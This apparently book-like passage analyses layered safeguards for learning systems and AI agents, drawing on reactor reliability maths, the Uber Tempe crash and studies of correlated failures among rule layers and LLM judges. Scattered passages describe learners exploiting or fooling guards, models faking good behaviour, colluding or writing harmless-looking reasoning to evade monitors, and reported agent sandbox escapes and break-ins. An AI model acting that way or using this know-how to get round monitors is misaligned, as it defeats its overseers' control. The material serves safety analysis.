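A learner that has learned the harm rule rarely triggers the guard. In the docking task, the learners in the third row of the table needed about one intervention per run. Learning the rule doesn't strengthen the guarantee, which already covered every learner, but it makes the machine much safer if the guard fails or somebody switches it off.

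A learner that relies on the guard keeps proposing harmful actions. In one experiment in *Learning When to Act*, the guard overrode the learned controller of a pendulum on 80.6 percent of steps, handing control to the fallback. This reliance makes the learner less safe without its guard. A guarantee that covers every learner still holds, unless engineers certified the fallback on the assumption that handovers would be rare.

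A learner that **works at the guard's edge** proposes actions that the guard only just allows. If the car earns points for arriving quickly, training favours holding 20 m/s until the guard is about to step in, roughly 35 metres from the wall. If the brakes slow the car by 5 m/s each second instead of the 6 m/s in the guard's model, the car needs 40 metres to stop and hits the wall. A more cautious learner that always starts braking at 45 metres stops in time with the same weak brakes.

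Projection can add to this tendency because it replaces each unsafe proposal with an action on the boundary of what the guard permits. Krasowski and colleagues note that the learner therefore tries boundary actions far more often than actions well inside the boundary.

If engineers estimated the risk by counting collisions while the cautious learner drove, this third outcome threatens the guarantee the most, because the learner's driving would never have revealed the weak brakes.

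Training can also make the guard's mistakes more frequent. If the guard wrongly accepts a harmful action that earns more points, reinforcement learning will make that action more common, even though the learner has no representation of the guard. Saunders and colleagues saw this in 2018, when a learner came to produce inputs that fooled a guard that was itself a learned model. A low error rate measured before training is weak evidence that such a guard will be reliable later, because training changes which of the guard's errors occur.

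## Why one guard is a weak foundation

The fifth premise of the argument for guards is that the guard makes no mistakes for a learner to exploit, because its code, hardware and fallback work whenever they are needed. Nobody can be certain of that, so designers need to know how much a small chance that it is false adds to the risk of harm. The answer depends heavily on how well they know the learner, which is a problem because the argument is meant to hold even if they don't know it at all.

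### Two ways to shut down a reactor

The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two emergency systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim they have no faults. Its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed, therefore had to be at most one in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Either system can shut down the reactor alone, so an accident can happen only if both fail.

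Suppose the secondary system also fails on one emergency in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates to conclude that both fail together once in a million emergencies would be a mistake, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Some emergencies are harder to handle than others. If one system fails, the emergency is probably a hard one, so the other system is more likely to fail too.

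For example, suppose one emergency in 100 is hard, and each system fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the easy ones. Each then fails on one emergency in 1,000 overall, but both fail together on

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000,

which is a hundred times as often as the multiplication suggests. To correct the error, an assessor would have to know how far the same emergencies are hard for both systems, and assessors rarely do.

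### Asking whether the simple system has a flaw

The analysis grew out of Littlewood's work helping to assess Sizewell B in the early 1990s. In it, A is the complex system and B is the simple one. It gets round the problem by having the assessor estimate the chance that B contains any flaw that could ever make it fail when needed, rather than how often B fails. Littlewood and Rushby call B *perfect* if it has no such flaw.

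A finished program either has a flaw or it doesn't. The probability that it has one comes from treating it as a random draw from all the programs that the same kind of development process might have produced for the job. If one in 100 of those programs would have a flaw, the chance that B is imperfect is one in 100.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. If A works in an emergency, the reactor shuts down.
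2. If B is perfect, the reactor shuts down whatever A does.
3. So the reactor can fail to shut down only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. B's flaw, if it has one, is there in every emergency. Learning that B is flawed therefore gives no information about whether A will fail in this particular emergency, so the assessor may multiply the two chances.

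If pA is A's probability of failure on demand and pB is the probability that B is imperfect, then

chance that both fail ≤ pA × pB.

With one in 1,000 for A and one in 100 for B, the limit is one in 100,000. Hard emergencies no longer invalidate the multiplication, because step 3 already assumes the worst case for them.

A learner with a guard is slightly different, since the learner causes the danger instead of helping to stop it. Littlewood and Rushby extend their result to this arrangement, in which a simple monitor watches a complex system. If a learner proposes something harmful once in 1,000 hours, and there is a one in 100 chance that its guard has a flaw that could make it miss a harmful proposal, the expected rate of harm is at most once in 100,000 hours. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for equipment that the learner and guard share, such as sensors.

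A classifier that screens a chatbot's text does not lower the risk estimated by this method. Developers have measured its misses, so pB, the probability that it is imperfect, is 1.

### Setting the learner's term to one

The two-channel calculation needs a value for pA, which an assessor would normally get by testing. Designers who decline to predict the learner have no such value. The only cautious choice is to assume that it attempts harm at every opportunity, which makes pA equal to 1. The limit becomes

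1 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,

and the whole claim rests on the guard, as it does in the bound of Wan and colleagues.

To get back to one in 100,000, the designers would have to be 99.999 percent sure that the guard has no flaw. For a simple, thoroughly verified component, Littlewood and Rushby consider a chance of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, although they hope assessors will eventually accept lower figures. They also say that realistic random testing can support claims of failure rates as low as about one in 10,000 demands for the complex system. Designers who ignore the learner's record could therefore be giving up a factor of 10,000 in the failure rate they can claim. For harms that the harm rule covers, part of that record is easy to collect, because the guard can log every proposal it rejects.

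The average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Suppose every car in a fleet has the same guard, and the fleet encounters a million situations in which the learner could do harm.

| | Guard perfect (99% chance) | Guard flawed (1% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner known to attempt harm on 1 occasion in 1,000 | No harm | About 1,000 harmful events at worst |
| Nothing known about the learner | No harm | Up to 1,000,000 harmful events |

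All the cars have the same flaw, so adding more does not spread this risk. The company would presumably stop the fleet after the first few accidents, but every car would be unprotected until then.

A guard also has several parts. If the danger detector, the switch and the fallback each have a one in 100 chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is seriously flawed can be as high as three in 100.

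When the only barrier fails, the outcome depends on the learner. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents being tested had broken into outside organisations' systems when the isolation of a test environment failed.

### Linked doubts

The multiplication is correct if the assessor knows both numbers. In practice, the assessor only has beliefs about them, and those beliefs can be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood what the system had to do, and so trust B less too.

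Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the developers misunderstood the job. If they did, A fails on one demand in 100 and B has a one in ten chance of being imperfect. If they didn't, neither ever fails. Averaged over both possibilities, the figures are still one in 1,000 for A and one in 100 for B. But the limit on the chance that both fail is now

1/10 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000,

ten times as high as before.

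Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some shared cause, such as a misunderstood requirement, defeats both systems. They assume that everything linking the assessor's doubts is inside C and treat the rest as independent:

chance of failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems. With the earlier figures for A and B, the total is about two in 100,000. Better components could not bring it below one in 100,000. If pA and pB were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000.

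One argument is that a guard is less likely to share the faults of the complex system it watches, because a simple check on a few safety properties has little in common with that system. That seems right for a guard with its own sensors. It is harder to believe if the same team wrote the harm rule and the learner's reward, since one misunderstanding could make both wrong.

### What a run of successful tests can show

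An assessor needs evidence that the guard is perfect, but testing provides little. A long run without failures may mean that the guard has no flaw or that it fails very rarely. Under the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successes might not raise confidence that the guard is perfect.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore settle for slightly less. They call B *quasi-perfect* if its probability of failure on demand is below some tiny number ε. A reactor that has two emergencies a year for 50 years needs its protection 100 times. If ε is one in 10,000, a quasi-perfect system has about a 99 percent chance of getting through all 100 without a failure, so in practice it is nearly as good as a perfect one. If pB now means the chance that B is *not* quasi-perfect, the limit becomes

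chance of failure ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

The added part covers the rare failures of a quasi-perfect B, which might all happen when A fails. Setting ε to zero gives the original result.

Tests can raise confidence in quasi-perfection, but slowly. In one illustration by Zhao and colleagues, 100,000 tests without a failure lower the upper limit on pB only from 78 to 74 percent. After ten million such tests, the limit is about 0.01 percent.

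They also show how much leftover doubt can raise the chance of failure. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that A fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and 95 percent sure that pB is at most one in 100. The average chance of failure could still be one in 20, because the two 5 percent doubts might coincide, with A always failing and B certainly flawed in that same 5 percent.

The figure is much lower if the assessor can rule out the worst cases. If it is certain that A fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 and that pB is no more than one in ten, the figure falls to about five in a million. If a learner replaces A and nobody can put any certain limit on its behaviour, the same formula gives one in 200, roughly a thousand times worse. Even a crude limit on how bad the learner can be would therefore lower the figure considerably.

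### A new learner with the same guard

A guard's failure rate in testing depends on both the guard and the test cases. Littlewood and Rushby accept such a rate only if the testers chose each kind of case exactly as often as it occurs in real use. In real use, the learner's behavior helps determine which cases the guard faces.

A guard's overall miss rate depends on which harmful proposals the learner makes. Suppose a guard misses one in 100,000 ordinary harmful proposals and one in ten hard-to-detect ones. If one in 10,000 of the learner's harmful proposals is hard to detect, the guard misses about one in 50,000 overall. If retraining the learner raises that share to one in ten, the guard misses about one in 100, even though its code hasn't changed. Training can cause this kind of shift if it rewards the learner when the guard misses a harmful proposal.

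A quasi-perfect guard has this problem because ε is a failure rate for a particular mixture of cases, whereas a truly perfect guard never fails. The reactor's ε was also chosen for 100 demands in 50 years, and a learner that needed ten rescues a day would make that many demands in ten days.

### False alarms that nothing can catch

Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk from false alarms separately. The harm from misses is proportional to how often the main system goes wrong, so a reliable main system keeps it small. The main system's reliability does not reduce the harm from false alarms, because the monitor runs all the time and only the monitor can raise an alarm. For misses, they consider a monitor with a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect very useful. If a false alarm could be serious, the designers may need that chance to be about one in a million, unless tests show that even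 a flawed monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor that checked the aircraft's data connections treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as an impossible reading. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were still trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there, because a false alarm was so dangerous and a strange reading was such poor evidence of a broken connection.

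Designers who try to prevent false alarms can also stop a guard from warning of real danger. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its engines stopped. The tanks that fed them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. The fuel computer in charge was giving correct commands that never reached the pumps, and the system did not count this as a failure. So the warning stayed off until the engines stopped, and the crew made an emergency landing in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added the condition to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have shown the problem much earlier and would seldom mislead.

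### The Uber accident in Tempe

Uber's engineers also held back a safeguard in a self-driving test car to avoid false alarms. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The times below are in seconds before and after the impact and come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

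| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| −5.6 | The car's radar first detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| −5.2 to −1.5 | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| −1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| −1 | The operator looks up |
| −0.2 | The software plans a gentle slowdown and sounds an alert |
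| −0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 63 km/h |
| +0.7 | The operator brakes |

The software discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Mistakes like these are normal in a system under development, and the NTSB focused on the safeguards that should have protected people from them.

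**The manufacturer's emergency braking was off.** Volvo's system could warn the driver of a collision and brake automatically. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the accident with its system on, varying the woman's speed and direction. The car missed her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre re-created the accident on a test track and also found that the system either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the car's speed.

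**Uber's own emergency braking was delayed and limited.** When the software detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it waited one second in case the alarm was false, without alerting the operator. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would slow the car gently and sound an alert, though hard braking might have made the impact survivable.

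The delay used up nearly all the remaining time. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At the braking rate police measured at the scene, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

**Uber had removed the second operator.** Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet made recording easier and the change let Uber run more cars. The NTSB points out that the second person could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

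The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She was looking down toward it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB found that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to react in time to prevent the collision. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

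The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing one. It also cited research showing that people are very bad at watching for failures in an automatic system, and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber's last safeguard against a death therefore had a well-known weakness, and Uber had no reliable way to notice when it failed.

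Nine months later Uber resumed testing with two operators, a camera that sent an alert when the driver looked away, and no delay before emergency braking. It had also resolved the technical conflict with Volvo's system by moving its own radars to another frequency, so Volvo's system could stay on.

### Whether a guard makes designers relax

The Uber accident is some evidence that designers can weaken one safeguard because they rely on another. Uber's engineers could accept a one-second delay in braking because they expected the operator to take over. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns one company and a human guard. Boredom isn't a problem for a small automatic guard, but designers might rely on it even more for that reason.

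The two-channel formula shows how such reliance can cancel the guard's benefit. Suppose a learner without a guard does harm on one occasion in 1,000. Adding a guard with a one in 100 chance of being flawed reduces the limit to one in 100,000. If the designers then save money on training and testing, and the learner comes to attempt harm on one occasion in ten, the limit returns to one in 1,000, and the designers still have to deal with the guard's false alarms.

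It is reasonable to hold a guarded system to a somewhat lower standard, and aviation guidelines explicitly allow this. Littlewood and Rushby cite a guideline that accepts a main system developed to level C, a middling standard, for a function that needs level A, the highest, as long as a level A monitor watches it. This can be a good use of effort, but level C still requires evidence about the main system, whereas the strong argument for guards requires none.

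Small cuts to safeguards can also add up without anyone noticing. Uber had technical or practical reasons for switching off Volvo's braking, delaying its own and removing the second operator. Each change was less dangerous while the other safeguards remained. According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no manager dedicated to assessing such risks. The head of operations did that work as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management.

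## Whether added layers fail together

Uber's test car had three safeguards behind its driving software, but Uber's decisions had weakened all of them before the accident. Engineers use several safeguards, a strategy called *defence in depth*, because they expect at least one to work when the others fail. A nuclear power station, for example, relies on dependable equipment, instruments that detect faults, and emergency plans in case those are not enough.

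Safety researchers often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes in each slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails. An accident happens only where the holes in every slice line up, so adding a safeguard helps only if it works in some conditions where all the others fail.

### Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safeguard that fails one time in 100 with ten that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together in

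0.1¹⁰ = 1 case in 10 billion.

Suppose one good safeguard fails one time in 100, while ten poor ones each fail one time in ten, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the poor safeguards fail independently, the chance of harm is one in 10 billion, which is 100 million times lower than with the good safeguard. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail in the same cases, and the chance of harm is still one in ten, which is ten times higher than with the good safeguard.

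Most safeguards fall between these extremes. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of several safeguards for one shared reason, such as a flood that stops every pump in a building, or an error in a document that two programming teams both worked from. Reliability engineers describe the problem with the *beta factor*, β, which is the share of a safeguard's failures whose cause disables the others too. If n safeguards each fail with probability p, and their remaining failures are unrelated, then

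chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

For safeguards that each fail one time in ten, this gives:

| Safeguards | No shared causes (β = 0) | A tenth of failures shared (β = 0.1) | All failures shared (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1% | 10% |

If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, a second safeguard still helps a great deal. After the third, more safeguards add almost nothing, because the shared cause alone defeats all of them in one case in 100. The allowance C in the reactor calculation set a minimum in the same way. To get below that minimum, designers have to know what the shared causes are and remove them.

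### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by a vote among the versions. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked independently, using the same specification, to write 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

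Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as there would have been if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

The students had not copied from each other. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the usual explanation: "people trained alike make similar mistakes in the same hard places". Eckhardt and Lee had already described this mathematically. If two components fail at average rates p₁ and p₂, and chance alone decides whether each fails on any particular case, then

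chance that both fail = p₁ × p₂ + covariance.

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other. In the example of the two reactor systems with hard and easy emergencies, the product was one in a million and the covariance was 99 in a million, so multiplying the two failure rates would leave out nearly all of the joint failures.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Ghanem cites two such repetitions from 2026 and reports that both found substantial common-mode failure, meaning that the programs often failed together. One would expect this from models that learned from much the same public code. In another study that Ghanem cites, nine language models wrote about 331,000 programs in C. At least 62 percent had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same errors. Goel and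 colleagues found that the mistakes of different language models become more alike as the models become more capable. Replacing both a learner and the model that checks it with better ones may therefore reduce mistakes overall but increase the share that the two have in common.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to defeat them

A guard is only one of the layers that AI developers use. They also try to make the learner less likely to attempt harm, with *alignment techniques*. Dung and Mai chose seven of these and asked which conditions could make each one fail:

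- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, using written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** developers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, and alter it.
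- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one.

The table gives their verdicts.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
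| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| Models collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
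| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are easy to add to existing models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer who uses all three therefore has much less protection than three independent layers would give. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, the last in the table, which is why Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in training a highly capable general-purpose model.

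These verdicts are theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. The verdicts also aren't entirely consistent. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both. Even a correct table would show only that two techniques can fail under the same condition, not how likely that condition is or whether both techniques would then fail in the same cases.

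One of their conclusions does not depend on the details. A safeguard that fails often but in different cases can be more useful than a reliable one that fails in the same cases as the existing safeguards. Suppose a guard misses 100 harmful actions out of 1,000. Adding a model that misses only 50, all among the same 100, would leave 50 undetected. Adding a crude filter that misses 200, but whose misses are unrelated to the guard's, would leave about 20.

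### Rules and judges on 1,119 agent actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, looked for this effect in guards for AI agents. An agent that can use software tools can delete a company's database with one command, so many operators check each command before it runs. They often combine a *rule layer*, which compares the command with a list of forbidden text patterns, and a *judge*, a language model that reads the command and answers "allow", "warn", "block" or "review" (refer it to a person).

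Yang used 1,119 written examples of agent actions, each labelled with the right answer. A guard should block 560, allow 379 and warn about 180. Yang left the warning cases out of the error rates. The rule layer had 174 patterns. Three of the four judges were Claude models from Anthropic, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yang withheld the human-written descriptions of the actions from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that gave the answer away.

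| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Observed joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The two judges missed the same action nearly five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. The rule layer and a judge together let through only a quarter as many harmful actions as the two judges did, even though the rule layer alone misses slightly more than a judge does. Someone who looked only at the individual miss rates would therefore have picked the worse pair.

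Yang expresses such results as a number of *effective layers*: how many independent layers of the same typical quality would miss as much as the real combination does. If P is the observed joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product), then

effective layers = ln P / ln g.

For the two judges, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, which gives 1.3 effective layers. For the rule layer and the judge, g is 0.119 and P is 0.0125, which gives 2.1 effective layers. The second result is slightly above two because that pair missed slightly fewer actions together than expected if their misses were independent, which could easily be chance.

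The measure can overstate the benefit of a second layer when one layer is much worse than the other. If a good guard misses 1 percent of harmful actions, a bad one misses 50 percent, and the bad guard catches nothing that the good one misses, then P is 0.01, g is 0.071, and the formula gives 1.7 effective layers instead of one. Yang therefore reports each result next to the lowest value that the two miss rates allow, which is close to one for the pairs in the table.

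Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three collections of examples, and pairing it with any of the other judges gave only 1.3 to 1.4 effective layers.

Yang also measured what a further layer catches when three judges are already in place. For each of the four ways to choose three judges out of four, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three failed to stop and the new layer caught. In this count, referring an action to a person counts as failing to stop it.

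| Layer added to three judges | Missed when used alone | Extra actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 17 to 28 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 17 to 28 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% | 0 to 13 |
| A crude list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 or 3 |

The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate by a fifth but added no protection, because every group of three judges already stopped the actions the new rules caught. The crude list missed six out of seven harmful actions but still stopped a few that got past three judges.

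### Counting a referral as a catch

The GPT-5.5 judge answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. If those referrals count as catches, it missed 1.4 percent of the harmful actions and was by far the most accurate judge. Counting them as misses raises its miss rate to 9.8 percent, which was ordinary among the judges.

| | Referrals count as catches | Referrals count as misses |
|---|---|---|
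| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Effective layers, two judges | 1.2–1.6 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Effective layers, rule layer and one judge | 1.8–2.1 | 1.9–2.1 |
| Effective layers, all four judges | 1.8 | 1.65 |

When Yang added this judge to the three Claude judges, it seemed to catch 21 actions that they had all missed, but eight of the 21 were referrals. The choice of how to count referrals reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred most, but it did not remove the gap between pairs of judges and pairs that include the rule layer.

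The right way to count the referrals depends on what the people who receive them do, and Yang had no data on that. If they wrongly approved one referred action in five, about nine of the 47 would get through. Adding the eight that the judge missed outright would bring the total to about 3 percent. If nobody reads the referrals and the actions go ahead after a delay, the total is 9.8 percent. An operator can find out which figure is closer by planting harmful test actions among the referrals.

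### How far the measurement goes

Yang found no sign that the rule layer and the judges fail together on these examples, but seven joint misses are too few to establish that they fail independently. The true joint miss rate for the pair in the first table could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6 percent, and the upper end is nearly double the rate expected if the two failed independently. Yang also set a formal test of independence, and no pairing of the rule layer with a judge passed it after correction for multiple tests.

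The pairing looks weaker on unfamiliar material. The standard rules did not cover one collection of examples, which dealt with cloud services, software supply chains and similar subjects. The rule layer missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in that collection, or 52.9 percent, compared with about 6 percent in the other two. Developers had tuned the rules on one of those two collections and had patched the rules after finding gaps with the other. A layer that misses half of all harmful actions lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently.

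Yang then tried 558 risky pieces of code collected by another team. The rule layer missed 431 of them, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. Pairing the rule layer with a judge gave results only about halfway between what we would expect if the two failed together and if they failed independently. Mixing rules and judges therefore kept its advantage, but the combined miss rate was no longer close to the product of the separate miss rates.

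The study's main limitation is that nobody was trying to defeat the guards. An attacker who knows the 174 patterns can write a command that matches none of them, which leaves only the judge to catch it. The attacker can also word the command to fool the judge. A learner that trains with the checks in place might come to do both without any plan to attack. An earlier study that Yang cites tested seven layers protecting a chatbot against an attacker who adapted to them. The correlation between failures was between 0.30 and 0.75 for every pair of layers the study could measure, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the two always fail together. But all the layers worked through the same chatbot, which may explain some of the correlation.

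Yang could not say why the judges fail together. Hard cases explain between 32 and 62 percent of the excess joint failures, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts referrals. Disguised commands fooled two judges at once less often than plain ones did. Without knowing the cause, developers can still measure the overlap, but they have little idea which change to the judges would reduce it.

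### What makes layers different in kind

Ghanem lists six things that two AI components can share:

1. the data they learned from;
2. the model that each one descends from;
3. the training procedure and the company behind it;
4. the surrounding software and instructions;
5. the method of checking, such as a learned judgement, a fixed rule or a proof;
6. the standard they check against.

A judge from a different company differs in the third respect and partly in the second. It was probably still trained on much of the same public text, and it checks in the same way. A rule layer uses a different method, which may be why adding one helped Yang's judges so much more than adding another judge did.

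Two layers can do better than independent ones if one is strong where the other is weak, which makes the covariance of their failures negative. Suppose half of all harmful actions are disguised commands and half are plain commands with unusual consequences. A rule layer misses 20 percent of the disguised commands and none of the plain ones, while a judge misses 20 percent of the plain commands and none of the disguised ones. Each misses 10 percent overall, but together they miss nothing. Littlewood and Miller showed that developers could in principle get this effect by making their teams use different methods.

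If two guards enforce the same harm rule, a mistake in the rule defeats both, however differently they work. In the drug pump, a fixed rule and a second computer might both assume the patient has healthy kidneys. A nurse who loads only 10 mg at a time adds a layer that doesn't depend on this assumption, because the pump cannot give more than it holds. This protection lasts until the next refill, when someone has to judge how much of the drug is still in the patient.

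Human reviewers differ in kind from a language model, but a review procedure can remove the benefit of that difference. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Operators can avoid this by showing the reviewer the proposed action first and the verdict afterwards, although each review then takes longer.

### What extra layers cost

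Every layer can raise false alarms, and one alarm is usually enough to stop the action. If ten layers each stop 1 percent of harmless actions, and their false alarms are independent, the system stops

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 percent

of harmless actions. So independence, which reduces misses, makes false alarms worse. Ten layers whose false alarms always coincided would stop only 1 percent.

Chatbot developers cut false alarms by passing only flagged cases on to a stricter check, but this makes misses more common. If the first check and the stricter check each independently miss 10 percent of harmful actions, together they miss 19 percent, because a harmful action escapes if either check misses it. Developers may use "layers" both for this arrangement and for one in which either check alone can block an action, so a list of layers does not show whether they make misses rarer or more common.

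Operators also need to keep checking their layers, because the layers may change after the overlap between them is measured. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of the 112 batches of requests to one judge with a different version of the model from the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field naming the model that had answered. When Yang reran another judge under new conditions, it raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, up from six, although the recorded version was the same.

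Extra safeguards can require a lot of computation and staff time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20 percent to the computation it monitors. OpenAI also expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Isolating its research computers more strictly took substantial engineering work and delayed research. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release while it strengthened these safeguards.

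### What developers now say about layering

Dung and Mai (2025) note that OpenAI listed defence in depth as a core principle and that Google DeepMind invoked it against deliberate misuse of AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI says the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone for highly capable models. The company now describes four layers of protection, which it weights differently at different stages. It depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's behaviour, and more on the model's own alignment after release, when the model has wider access.

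OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a full argument about a system's risks with evidence for each step, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

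OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. One guideline is meant to keep training from undermining monitoring. OpenAI's monitors read the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. If the automated graders that score the model during training could read this reasoning too, the model might learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still behaving harmfully. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from the graders.

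Some evidence suggests that the layers can cover for each other. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September incident in which a model in training got onto the live internet through a wrongly configured DNS, the system that translates web addresses. The monitoring system flagged this containment failure within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But the alert came after the model was already online, so it would have been too late to prevent harm done within those 15 minutes.

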